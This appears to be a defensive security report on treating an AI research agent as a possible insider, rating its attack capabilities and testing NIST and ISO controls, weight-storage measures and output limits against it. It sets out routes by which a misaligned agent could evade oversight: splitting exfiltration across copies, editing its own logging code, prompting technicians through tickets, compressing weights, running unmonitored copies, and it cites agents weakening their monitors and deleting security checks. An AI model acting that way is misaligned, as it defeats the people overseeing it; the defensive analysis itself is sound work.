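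Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect record would happen less than about 5% of the time. On RAND's scale, a success rate of 78% would score a 4 and anything above 80% a 5. But RAND's scores are for an arbitrary target, and repeated runs on one network are weak evidence of how the models would do on others.

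The test conditions also limit what the result means for the research agent:

- **No defenders.** The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team responding to alerts. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.
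- **Safeguards off.** AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Those safeguards mainly exist to stop people from misusing a model, and it is unclear how much they would restrain a model pursuing a goal of its own.
- **A simplified network.** Help Net Security notes that AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and that the network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services. But Infosecurity Magazine also reports the NCSC's view that it may be more secure than many real company networks.
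- **A head start.** A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.

The head start makes the result weaker evidence about outside hackers but more relevant to the research agent, which starts even further inside, with valid credentials. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately, which would help show how much a model's success depends on its access.

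A model that succeeds on a cyber range may be less skilled at other things an attacker needs to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on several measures, apparently since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but suggests that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Breaking into a system gives quick feedback, since a login either works or fails, but an attacker trying to stay hidden gets very little feedback until someone notices. A model could therefore be much better at getting into systems than at hiding afterwards, although this is an inference that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

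### Placing the agent by skill, access or number of copies

If the developer goes by skill alone, the AISI result suggests at least OC3 for attacks on computer networks. It cannot show that a model has reached OC5's expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art", because AISI compared the models with a known problem and not with the secret methods of intelligence services. Cost is a poor guide to skill here, since an OC1 attacker's entire $1,000 budget would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, each apparently showing skill well beyond what RAND expected of an amateur.

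The simplest way to place the agent by starting access is to classify it as an insider under OC3. One reason to do so is that SL3 already includes an insider-threat programme. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart argued for treating AI models as a new type of insider, partly because they may act with more autonomy than insider security has had to handle.

The research agent has both skill and access, but OC3 combines skilled gangs that lack access with less skilled insiders who have it. RAND grouped these attackers because defending against either takes a similar investment, and SL3 contains the measures needed for each. This matters for monitoring logs, which RAND's measures don't protect at the hardware level until SL4. At SL3, a developer might reasonably hope that skilled attackers won't reach the logs and that most employees couldn't alter them without leaving traces. The developer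 can't safely assume either about an agent that can attack networks and also proposes changes to the machines that hold the logs.

The agent falls into a much higher category when it is placed by number of copies. If its chip quota allows 200 copies to run at once, together they would work 4,800 hours a day, roughly two and a half years of one person's working time. In about six weeks they would match the 100 person-years of an OC4 operation.

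That calculation overstates their strength in one respect. OC4 involves people from several professions, whereas 200 copies of a model share the same knowledge and blind spots. If one copy overlooks a flaw, the others may well overlook it too. But copies also have an advantage over a team of people. Ten dishonest engineers would have to find one another and keep a secret, while copies of a misaligned model would probably start with the same goal.

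Many copies also undermine RAND's general rule of leaving an attack to a higher level if it scores only 1. A score of 1 can still mean a success rate of up to 20% per operation, and RAND notes that the overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. The real figure would be lower because copies of the same model are not fully independent and failed attempts may raise alarms, but with 200 copies of an agent, the attack may still be too likely to succeed to ignore.

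Given these problems, a cautious developer might file the agent under OC5 and aim for SL5. This looks like the safe choice, but it misleads in a few ways:

- It sets a target that the developer can't meet in time. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, while the research agent is already at work.
- It directs money towards guards, shielded rooms and protection for executives, which do little about an agent that is already inside the network.
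- It can make the defences seem deeper than they are. SL5 calls for eight independent security layers, but if the agent can propose changes to the files that configure three of them, those three are not independent of one another where the agent is concerned.

A developer worried about foreign states may still need SL5, but reaching it does not settle what to do about the agent.

### A capability profile for the research agent

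A profile rates the agent separately on each thing that makes an attacker dangerous. The ratings below assume the agent runs on a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column shows selected measures from RAND's lists and the level at which each first appears.

| Axis | The research agent | Nearest category | Measures to consider first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | strong at network attacks, uneven elsewhere | at least OC3, for digital attacks only | very frequent software updates (SL3); a security team that can find unknown flaws (SL4) |
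| Speed | took over a test network in less than a day | none | automated anomaly detection and policies enforced through code (SL3) |
| Copies | as many as its chip quota allows | up to OC4 by hours worked | monitoring of weight copies across the network (SL2) |
| Starting access | valid credentials for code, jobs, storage and proposed changes | the insider part of OC3 | approval by several people for sensitive actions, and tests that simulate an insider (SL3) |
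| Money | none of its own, but a supply of computing time | below OC1 in cash | none specific |
| Physical reach | none, except through people | below OC1 | training for staff who might act on its requests (SL1) |
| Patience | days in a single run, possibly months across many | OC1 to OC3 | frequent checks against a known good configuration (SL3) |
| Secrecy | unknown against an alert security team | unknown | decoy systems (SL3); logs protected in hardware (SL4) |

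RAND's categories give better attackers more time but do not account for how fast they work. If an attack takes 15 hours, a weekly review might not find it until it is over. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh urges organisations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

**Money** is hard to rate because the agent has no bank account but uses computing that the developer pays for. It can't offer a bribe or buy a software vulnerability from a broker, but the AISI figures suggest that it can do a lot with a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. The rating should account for both the agent's computing quota and any purchasing permissions, because an agent that could also order cloud services would need a higher rating. RAND's lists include no security measure aimed at an attacker who spends the victim's own budget.

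**Physical reach** could also change with a small permission. The agent can't enter a server room, but if it can file maintenance tickets, it might get a technician to plug in a drive or move a cable without bribing or threatening anybody. RAND's social engineering scores are relevant here, since even amateurs get a 3 for tricking staff.

**Patience** depends on what carries over from one run to the next. GPT-6 Astra's median run in the AISI test lasted nearly two days, much shorter than the months RAND allows an OC3 attacker. The research agent may forget everything when a task ends, but it edits a codebase that later runs will read, so a comment or configuration setting could pass a plan to them. Even without memory, later runs of the same model would probably have the same goal and could take opportunities as they arose.

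**Secrecy** should stay marked as unknown until somebody tests it against the developer's own monitoring. The AISI models did not demonstrate stealth, but the range had no security team for them to evade, so that result does not justify a rating of "low". The research agent also has an advantage over a hacker, because its ordinary work gives it legitimate reasons to open checkpoints and change code.

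The measures in the table come from four of RAND's five security levels, so no single category would have produced the list. The profile cannot replace the developer's chosen security level, because the developer must still defend against human attackers, who can attack physically. But it identifies measures that a developer at SL3 might need to take early, such as hardware protection for logs. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures with long lead times when an organisation has to reach several levels quickly. An agent that is already dangerous on one axis seems an equally good reason for an exception.

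Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh thinks the tools, standards and frameworks needed against AI-powered attacks already exist and that only the urgency is new. The profile partly supports this, because most of its measures come from a report published in 2024. But Haigh was advising organisations about attacks on their networks, not about agents they had given credentials to. Existing lists offer the least on the axes where the agent differs most from a human attacker, especially the number of copies and the use of the developer's own computing resources.

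### How often to redo the placement

The evidence on skill goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete an earlier range, a simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. By 1 December, two models had beaten the hardened range. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". If a developer had placed its agent on a capability scale in April and planned to review the placement a year later, the estimate would have been badly out of date by December.

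Small updates can matter too. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run, but the newer model's median run took 64% less time and cost 61% less. A pass-or-fail test would have shown no change, even though a defender had far less time to respond.

RAND's scores have the same problem. Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five attacks specific to AI, but not the discovery of unknown software flaws. Yet in May 2025 Thiergart described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel. A team using the 2024 scores should therefore recheck the unmarked attacks too.

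It seems sensible to redo the profile whenever one of these things happens:

- the developer changes or retrains the model behind the agent
- the agent gets a new tool, credential or kind of task
- its chip quota grows substantially
- a comparable model passes a test that earlier models failed.

A review every three months would catch changes that nobody reported. The company needs an internal process for the first three triggers, because an engineer who raises the agent's quota to finish an experiment may not realise that this changes the threat model.

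Even a fresh test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves a range on every run might also solve a much harder one. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. A model may also recognise a test and hold back.

The length of the tests is another limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long the tasks it completes half the time would take a skilled human. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said that most tasks behind its original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. Tasks this short can't show whether a model could sustain a project that would take a person three months, the kind of effort RAND attributes to OC3.

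The lower bound applies only to ability under the test's conditions, since a live company's security team might stop a model that succeeds in every run on an undefended range. The developer therefore needs two separate figures: the difficulty of the hardest task the model has completed, and the share of its attempts that the developer's defences catch. If the model has solved every run of the hardest available test, the developer should record its skill in the profile as "at least" that level and plan defences for something stronger.

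## Testing which controls still work when the model is the adversary

Once a developer knows roughly what its research agent could do, it has to work out which of its existing controls would stop the agent, and the controls' names are little help. A locked door and a signed confidentiality agreement both protect secrets, but unlike the door, the agreement works only on someone who can be sued.

Most published selections of controls for AI start from attacks on AI systems. NIST's outline for predictive AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), matches controls to known attacks. Its list of candidate controls is still incomplete and has none from the awareness-training or personnel families. Kressel and colleagues organise their selection by threat and by the part of the system at risk. Neither method shows which controls fail when the model is the attacker.

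In Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) judge that least privilege and isolation, which are used against human insiders, also work against AI agents, while deterrence, human-speed review and multi-party approval get weaker. The five questions below extend that judgement into a procedure for testing any control. The procedure and its verdicts are this report's analysis, not guidance from NIST or ISO.

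### Five questions about a control

The assessor should first write down how the company implements the control and which loss it is meant to prevent, since a control that stops a copied checkpoint may do nothing about a spoiled training run. Then the assessor asks:

1. Does something the model cannot alter enforce the control? A limit built into hardware that the agent can't reach qualifies. A firewall rule in the infrastructure files doesn't, because the research agent proposes edits to those files. Permissions on paper aren't enough for a yes either. National Law Review reports that the October 2026 guidance from NIST and its partner agencies tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

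2. Does it depend on fear of punishment? Many companies let staff read more than they need and count on the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit to stop them from taking it elsewhere. Phuong and colleagues give theft of data and intellectual property as an example of a threat that companies have handled mainly through deterrence.

3. Does it depend on the attacker being slow or few? Weekly log reviews assume a slow attacker, and a team that can investigate two suspicious employees can't investigate 200 agents. Phuong and colleagues put insider threats at under 0.1% of human employees, but warn that the share could be close to 100% for a company's AI agents.

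4. Does it depend on two parties being independent? NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. Rotation achieves nothing if every candidate is a copy of the same model. *SentinelAgent* (2026), which maps 20 SP 800-53 controls to systems of cooperating agents, interprets separation of duties as requiring at least two agents for high-impact operations. Two copies of the research agent would meet that requirement without being independent.

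5. Does the model operate or maintain it? An alarm can run on a machine the agent has no access to and still fail, if the security team has asked the agent to decide which alerts are noise.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts:

- **Holds as written:** the model can't alter the enforcement, and the answer to the other four questions is no.
- **Needs new settings:** at least one answer is unfavourable, but the developer can fix it by changing a number, a location or the party who does the job. SP 800-53 leaves many such details for the organisation to fill in, so the control's text can often stay the same.
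- **Loses its basis:** the control works through something a model lacks, such as a career or a criminal record, and no setting can supply it.

A verdict applies only to the agent, so the developer may still need a control to defend against people even if it loses its basis against the agent. The verdict also depends on how the control is deployed. Two developers with identical firewalls could reach different verdicts if only one lets its agent edit the rules.

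### Physical access control: holds as written

PE-3 requires an organisation to control who enters its facilities. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues adds vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from following an authorised person inside. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that hold the most sensitive information.

The research agent can't walk through a door, and running more copies of it doesn't help. The door doesn't depend on deterring the agent, and the two people inside are independent of the agent and, hopefully, of each other. Alteration and maintenance need a closer look because electronic locks often take instructions from a badge server. If the agent can propose changes to that server or writes its software, the developer should take that work away from it. Otherwise, PE-3 still works as written.

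Locks don't stop an AI agent from acting indirectly, such as through a maintenance ticket that a technician acts on. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists infrastructure control systems as another indirect route and notes that autonomous robots are starting to let AI act on its surroundings directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared an example safety case with UK guidance on insider risk and found that it overlooked an AI's possible influence over employees, who might help the AI without realising.

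*SentinelAgent* omits PE-2, the control on physical access authorisations, from its mapping because PE-2 applies only to human users. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a developer that skips all physical controls may never check who maintains the badge server.

### Rate limits and session timeouts: need new settings

Several NIST access controls limit how long or how heavily an account can use a system. AC-10 caps the number of simultaneous sessions, AC-11 locks a device after a period of inactivity, and AC-12 ends a session under conditions the organisation defines. NIST's moderate and high baselines both include AC-11 and AC-12, but only the high baseline includes AC-10. The moderate baseline, which NIST's planned AI overlays assume, therefore does not require developers to cap the number of sessions their agents open.

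An inactivity timeout protects a computer that someone has left unattended. If the research agent works nonstop for two days, a 15-minute timer never runs out. The developer could instead define the trigger for AC-12 as the end of the assigned task, or a fixed number of hours regardless of activity. Controls based on working hours have a similar problem. NIST's examples of atypical account use are logins at odd times or from odd places, but the agent works at all hours from the same data centre.

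Rate limits fail in a different way, because many copies of the model can act at once. Suppose a storage service limits each session to 10 megabytes a second, and an agent tries to download a terabyte of private training data. One session would need about 28 hours, so a security team would have a fair chance of noticing. If 200 copies each open a session and divide the data between them, they need just over eight minutes. A single limit of 10 megabytes a second across all the copies brings the time back to about 28 hours.

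Some standards already use rate limits against AI-related attacks, but with a different attacker in mind. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards body, suggests limiting how fast outside customers can query a model, so that an attacker can't easily reverse-engineer it. The same idea works on internal services if the developer makes a few changes:

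- count every copy of the agent against one shared limit
- limit the total for a task as well as the rate per minute
- keep the limits out of any file the agent edits, and don't ask it to tune them
- pause the agent automatically when it reaches a limit.

An automatic pause matters because an email to the security team may arrive too late. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can respond. Tighter limits slow research, but Phuong and colleagues note that agents tolerate friction in their work better than employees do, so developers can impose restrictions on agents that would damage morale if applied to staff.

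### Security-awareness training: loses its basis

AT-2 requires organisations to train their system users, and Annex A includes a similar people control. Training teaches staff to recognise suspicious emails, follow the rules and report anything odd. The assumption is that most staff would rather not cause a breach and need only the knowledge to avoid one. Training cannot force them to comply, and it works partly by reminding them of the penalties for breaking the rules.

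The nearest equivalent for the research agent is a set of security rules in its instructions. These rules might prevent some mistakes, but a misaligned agent breaks rules it already knows. One reply to *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that deletes security checks despite instructions to leave them alone.

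More of the same machine-learning training can't be the control that contains a misaligned model, because that training has already failed to give the model the intended goals. This is true even though a developer can train a model far more intensively than any company trains its staff.

The developer should still train its human staff, and the training should cover the agent as a possible adversary. ETSI already requires security training to cover AI threats and to suit each person's role. For example, an engineer who approves infrastructure edits should learn to check the agent's explanation of an edit, and a technician should learn to confirm an unusual maintenance request with a person.

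### Verdicts for 22 controls

The verdicts in this table assume the research agent has the access described earlier, and they are this report's analysis except where a published source supports them. For the row on incident handling, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the concern that isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because the agent can use many tools and connected services. The row on insider-threat programmes draws on NIST's discussion of PM-12, which emphasises human resources records because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes.

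| Control | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **SP 800-53** | | |
| AC-3(3) Mandatory access control | holds as written | its text bars users and processes from changing the access rules |
| AC-5 Separation of duties | needs new settings | two copies of one model are not independent |
| AC-6 Least privilege | holds as written | the system checks permissions, whatever the motive |
| AC-12 Session termination | needs new settings | a busy agent never triggers an inactivity timer |
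| AT-2 Awareness training | loses its basis | a misaligned agent doesn't lack knowledge of the rules |
| AU-9 Protection of audit information | needs new settings | the agent proposes changes to machines that hold logs |
| CM-3 Configuration change control | needs new settings | the approver must not be the agent or a copy of it |
| CP-9 System backup | needs new settings | one backup must be beyond the reach of the agent's credentials |
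| IA-2(1) Multi-factor authentication | holds as written | a physical key stops the agent from logging in as an engineer |
| IR-4 Incident handling | needs new settings | isolating one machine may leave the agent running elsewhere |
| PE-3 Physical access control | holds as written | the agent can't enter the building |
| PM-12 Insider threat programme | needs new settings | the agent has no workplace record of grievances |
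| PS-3 Personnel screening | loses its basis | a criminal record check has nothing to find |
| RA-5 Vulnerability scanning | needs new settings | the agent may find a flaw between scans |
| SC-39 Process isolation | holds as written | the operating system separates processes whoever starts them |
| SI-7(15) Code authentication | holds as written | unsigned code won't run if the agent can't reach the signing keys |
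| **ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A** | | |
| 5.35 Independent review (organisational) | needs new settings | reviewers need evidence that the agent didn't write |
| 6.4 Disciplinary process (people) | loses its basis | the agent has no job to lose |
| 6.6 Confidentiality agreements (people) | loses its basis | nobody can sue the agent |
| 7.4 Physical security monitoring (physical) | holds as written | cameras and alarms cover the people it might act through |
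| 8.6 Capacity management (technological) | needs new settings | unexplained computing use should count as a security event |
| 8.31 Separation of development, test and production (technological) | needs new settings | an agent with credentials for each environment connects them |

Half of the 22 controls in the table need new settings, and four lose their basis. These shares depend on which controls are in the table, so they are not an estimate for the whole catalogue. A developer would also need to check every control marked "holds" against its own systems. Process isolation, for example, fails if the agent finds an unpatched flaw in the operating system.

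### How much carries over from human insiders

The best argument for optimism is that good security teams already plan for insiders who have valid logins and detailed knowledge and want to stay hidden. Many of their defences would work the same way whether the insider was a person or an AI model. Phuong and colleagues observe that human and AI adversaries may use many of the same methods, such as gaining extra privileges and moving from one system to another. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to adapt its established insider measures to AI models.

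Cloud computing offers further support. The LessWrong essay describes how Amazon's cloud business uses automated restrictions, which need no human judgement, to try to keep each customer's data safe from other customers, whatever code they run. Amazon has many customers, their programs run fast, and it knows little about their intentions, so a defence that works against them doesn't rely on the assumptions that fail for an agent.

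The same essay explains why this may not be enough. Because engineers need broad access, companies protect themselves from them with more labour-intensive controls, namely code review and approval by several people. Engineers also can't keep probing the defences, since a company that catches them can fire them or have them arrested. The essay argues that AI agents combine the hard parts of defending against insiders and outsiders, because they need an insider's access and may outnumber the defenders as outsiders do.

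Several people who replied to the essay questioned whether agents need so much access. One guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. The general idea is plausible, because companies already keep most developers away from production databases. Another pointed out a drawback of using identical agents. A company with 100 developers can dismiss a bad one and lose about 1% of the team, but if one of 100 copies of a model misbehaves, any restriction the company imposes has to apply to all of them.

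How far the optimistic argument applies therefore depends on how much access the research agent needs. If it can do its job through a few narrow, automated interfaces, the developer can treat it much like a cloud customer. If it needs the same freedom as an engineer, the developer relies more on review and approval, which are among the controls that need the most rework.

### Controls that the model maintains

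The optimistic argument also depends on the defences staying separate from the insider. Suppose the research agent spends a year improving the software that collects logs. Each edit is sensible, and an engineer approves it. By the end of the year, the agent has written most of the code that selects which events to record, although nobody decided to put it in charge of logging. The log store still has its own permissions, and an assessor would still find the control in place. But the agent knows which events the logs leave out and chose many of those omissions itself.

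The strongest case against relying on established controls is that the model could have altered them, which is a problem even for controls that would work on any other insider. An operating system may separate processes regardless of who started them, but whether that separation can be trusted depends on who wrote the system's last update. There is already some evidence that agents interfere with oversight. The opinion piece in TechRadar says that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than as evidence. National Law Review reports that NIST and its partner agencies want to keep agents away from monitors and logs. The agencies also advise investigators to cross-check facts with people and with models from a different family.

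Human administrators also maintain systems that constrain them, and the standard safeguard is to divide the work. According to one reply to the LessWrong essay, from someone with a background in systems administration, large companies ideally have separate teams for the logging and access-control systems, so the administrators who run everything else can't change them. This works less well for AI if both teams use the same model. Phuong and colleagues expect that AI systems could soon drive a sizable share of an AI company's core functions, so a developer may have to deliberately keep some teams from using the model.

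The sensible compromise is for people to maintain a short list of controls without the agent's help. For this developer, the list would probably include the system that grants access, the log store, the network boundary, the code-signing keys and the scheduler's quotas. The list should stay short because human upkeep is slow and people will miss bugs the agent would have caught. The developer should also recheck who maintains each control whenever it redoes the agent's capability profile.

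## Protecting weights from the model that runs on them

When the research agent works, software on the cluster loads the weights into the chips, does the calculations and returns text. This process does not let the model read the weight file. The agent can reach the weights only through its storage credential and the jobs it runs, so a developer can block that access and still let the agent run. RAND's measures for protecting weights from thieves already do much of this.

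### Central storage and narrow interfaces at SL3

At SL3, RAND recommends that developers keep weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do not share space with less secure work. Researchers can no longer make extra copies at will. This eliminates forgotten checkpoints on poorly guarded servers, which a human thief could steal. It helps at least as much against the research agent, which is well placed to find such checkpoints because it reads the logs and infrastructure files.

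Even authorised users lose direct read access. They work through an interface, which the developer can build in one of three ways:

- **Reviewed functions.** The security team certifies a few operations as hard to abuse. In ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. For fine-tuning, one function runs the model forward and another passes the training signal back through it.
- **Free code with limited output.** Users run whatever code they like next to the weights, but very little data comes out, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
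- **An isolated room.** Engineers work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connections, and security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

Reviewed functions are the best way for the agent to work with the weights, because they let it request a fine-tuning run and get the results without opening a checkpoint. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends a narrow, hardened interface for every application that uses the weights. It also warns that someone with ordinary query access can recover approximate weights or details of the architecture over time.

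The certification has to be strict. RAND points out that a function that returns one weight by its position can leak the whole model if called often enough. An engineer could script those calls as easily as an agent could, but the agent's calls might stand out less because its normal work already consists of many automated jobs.

The other two interfaces rely on human limits. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB of output a month for each approved researcher, which is plenty for a person, who can't read more than about 100 bits a second. An agent reads logs and results much faster, so it could use up the quota on honest work, and the security team would soon be under pressure to raise it. The isolated room works because people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper. An agent running there can't leave the room, but it has the weights and free use of the computers in it.

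RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) needs full access to the weights and so satisfies none of these three interfaces. If the research agent does that kind of work, the developer must first build new tools for it.

### Hardware limits and confidential computing at SL4

SL4 limits output on every continuous connection between the weight store and the outside, and enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. RAND's example is a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits a second.

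Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argues for limiting how much data can leave the servers. Weights are so large that even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers might be unable to get them out under such a limit. The limit might also stop the research agent, since all its copies would share the same cable.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip runs its work inside a protected area of hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND says that when this is used to protect weights, the encryption key must never leave the protected area, only audited and signed code may run there, and that code may output only the model's response.

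With confidential computing, a thief who controls the host computer finds only encrypted data. The agent would face the same obstacle if a bad infrastructure edit gave it control of a host. But confidential computing protects a workload from its host, and here the workload is the misaligned model itself. The hardware runs that model like any other, keeping its memory private and delivering its answers. It can prove which code is running but not what the model is trying to achieve. It could even hinder a security team's attempts to inspect the model, unless the audited code includes the monitoring.

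The hardware also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depended on the host's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that vendors did not claim to withstand physical attacks. The physical gap matters little for an agent that can't touch the machine. The dependence on the processor matters more, because an agent that controls the host could look for weaknesses there. Current products also can't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, which combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. An agent that routinely writes research code could plausibly find such a sequence.

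### Isolated networks and weight enclaves at SL5

RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output its weights, though RAND knew of no working example in 2024. The other is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 GB may leave it each month by any route, including discs and paper, and several people must approve each removal. A human thief has to get past the guards and those reviewers, while a misaligned model on the network has no internet connection and would need a person's help or a flaw in the isolation to send anything out.

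The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues develops this into a fuller design. All development of the protected models happens on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks but can span several buildings joined by encrypted links. Training, fine-tuning and inference (running the model to get answers) take place in "weight enclaves" inside that network.

In the draft's design, only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave stays in one building and has no direct network link to the others, so data too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

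AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments, which are physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Code there doesn't have to pass the full human review, so research can still move quickly.

This design would keep the research agent's weights and the calculations that produce its text in an enclave, and its tools, code and experiments in the wider network. The agent could edit training code, but that code would not be used on a protected model until it had been tested and signed. Although the draft defers defences specific to misaligned models, this separation is probably its most useful feature against such a model.

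However, the bandwidth cap conflicts with the separation. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by moving data-heavy systems into the enclave, which would put more of the agent's work next to the weights. It also suggests removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. A monitor outside would then miss some of the most informative text, so the developer would need to run one inside.

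The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. But a developer could build a weaker version of the split between an agent's tools and its weights much earlier than SL5, because that separation doesn't require shielded rooms.

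### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives a security team time to notice. At 100 megabits per second, the copy takes about 22 hours, and the team might miss it over a weekend.

The table adds RAND's two example limits, a smaller model and two degrees of compression.

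| Limit on output | 1 TB model | 100 GB model | 1 TB compressed 16 times | 1 TB compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 50 GB per month (SL5 example) | 20 months | 2 months | 5 to 6 weeks | 6 days |
| 50 GB per year (SL4 example for a 1 TB model) | 20 years | 2 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |

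The SL5 figure, which looks looser than the SL4 one, covers reviewed removals on discs and paper as well as network traffic. SL5 also includes every SL4 measure, so the tighter SL4 limit would still apply to continuous connections.

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models to make them cheap to run, which limits how much they can compress them. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about one-sixteenth of its size, then trained it on a billion tokens (word fragments). Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

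A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to roughly a tenth of its original size, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The evidence for compression of 100 times or more comes mainly from a 70-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full tests. Compression of 16 times therefore seems a reasonable planning assumption, and 100 times a cautious worst case. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory.

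The research agent would find some of this easier than an outside thief would. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a defender might notice the computation used for compression, but the agent has its own chip quota, and compressing models is normal research. The agent would have more trouble afterwards, because it would need chips outside the company to repair and run the stolen model.

A smaller model weakens the output limit in the same way as compression. If the developer chose its cable for a one-terabyte model, a 100 GB model could be copied out in a tenth of the time. RAND warns that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

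The agent might also train a smaller model on its own outputs, a technique called distillation, without moving any weights across a boundary. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original. Still, an agent in a confined environment would have both chips and the text it generates to train with, so it would make sense for the developer to require approval for any large training run that uses the agent's output.

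### Harm that doesn't require taking the weights

A thief has to move the weights because the thief can't use them freely on the developer's machines. The research agent already runs on those machines. If it could start extra copies of itself in unmonitored jobs, it would have the weights and the computing power without stealing anything or triggering the output limits.

RAND's closest measure is an SL3 rule that sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that bypasses the usual monitoring and limits. To apply it here, the developer would need to account for every process that loads the weights and every job that sends requests to the model. Enclaves make it easier to account for the processes because only signed code can load the weights. They help less with the jobs, since a job in a confined environment may have a legitimate reason to call the model.

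Weight protection also does very little against sabotage. A one-kilobyte edit that spoils a training run would pass through the 13-kilobit cable in less than a second. RAND's SL3 measures include frequently comparing security software with a trusted master copy, and RAND notes that developers could extend this to protect the integrity of other systems. The comparison would expose an unauthorised change, but not a harmful edit that an engineer had approved and added to the master copy. Nevo wants developers to harden interfaces against "unilateral modification" as well as theft. This could stop the agent from overwriting a good checkpoint, but the agent could still sabotage a checkpoint while helping to train it.

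Short secrets are just as hard to contain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs so that a thief who hides data in them is either caught or forced to leak it slowly. These checks help when an attacker has taken over a server and altered the text. But if a misaligned model chose the words itself, rerunning the same model would presumably produce the same words, so the checks would find nothing wrong.

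### Disputes over output limits and access

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

Agents strengthen both sides of this argument, because the limit holds however many agents there are, while their legitimate output grows with their number. Suppose 200 copies of the research agent each produce 100 tokens a second, at about 17 bits per token. Together they send roughly 330 kilobits a second, some 26 times what the SL4 cable allows. That is about 1.3 terabytes a year, slightly more than the model itself. According to a reply under Greenblatt's essay, a core assumption of upload limits is that a company's normal output and its weights are of comparable size, so this example is near the point where such limits become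 usable.

Compression can help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's answers to 3% to 4% of their original size by having the model rewrite them briefly and then encoding them efficiently. With that much compression, the 200 copies would need 10 to 13 kilobits a second, which just about fits through the cable.

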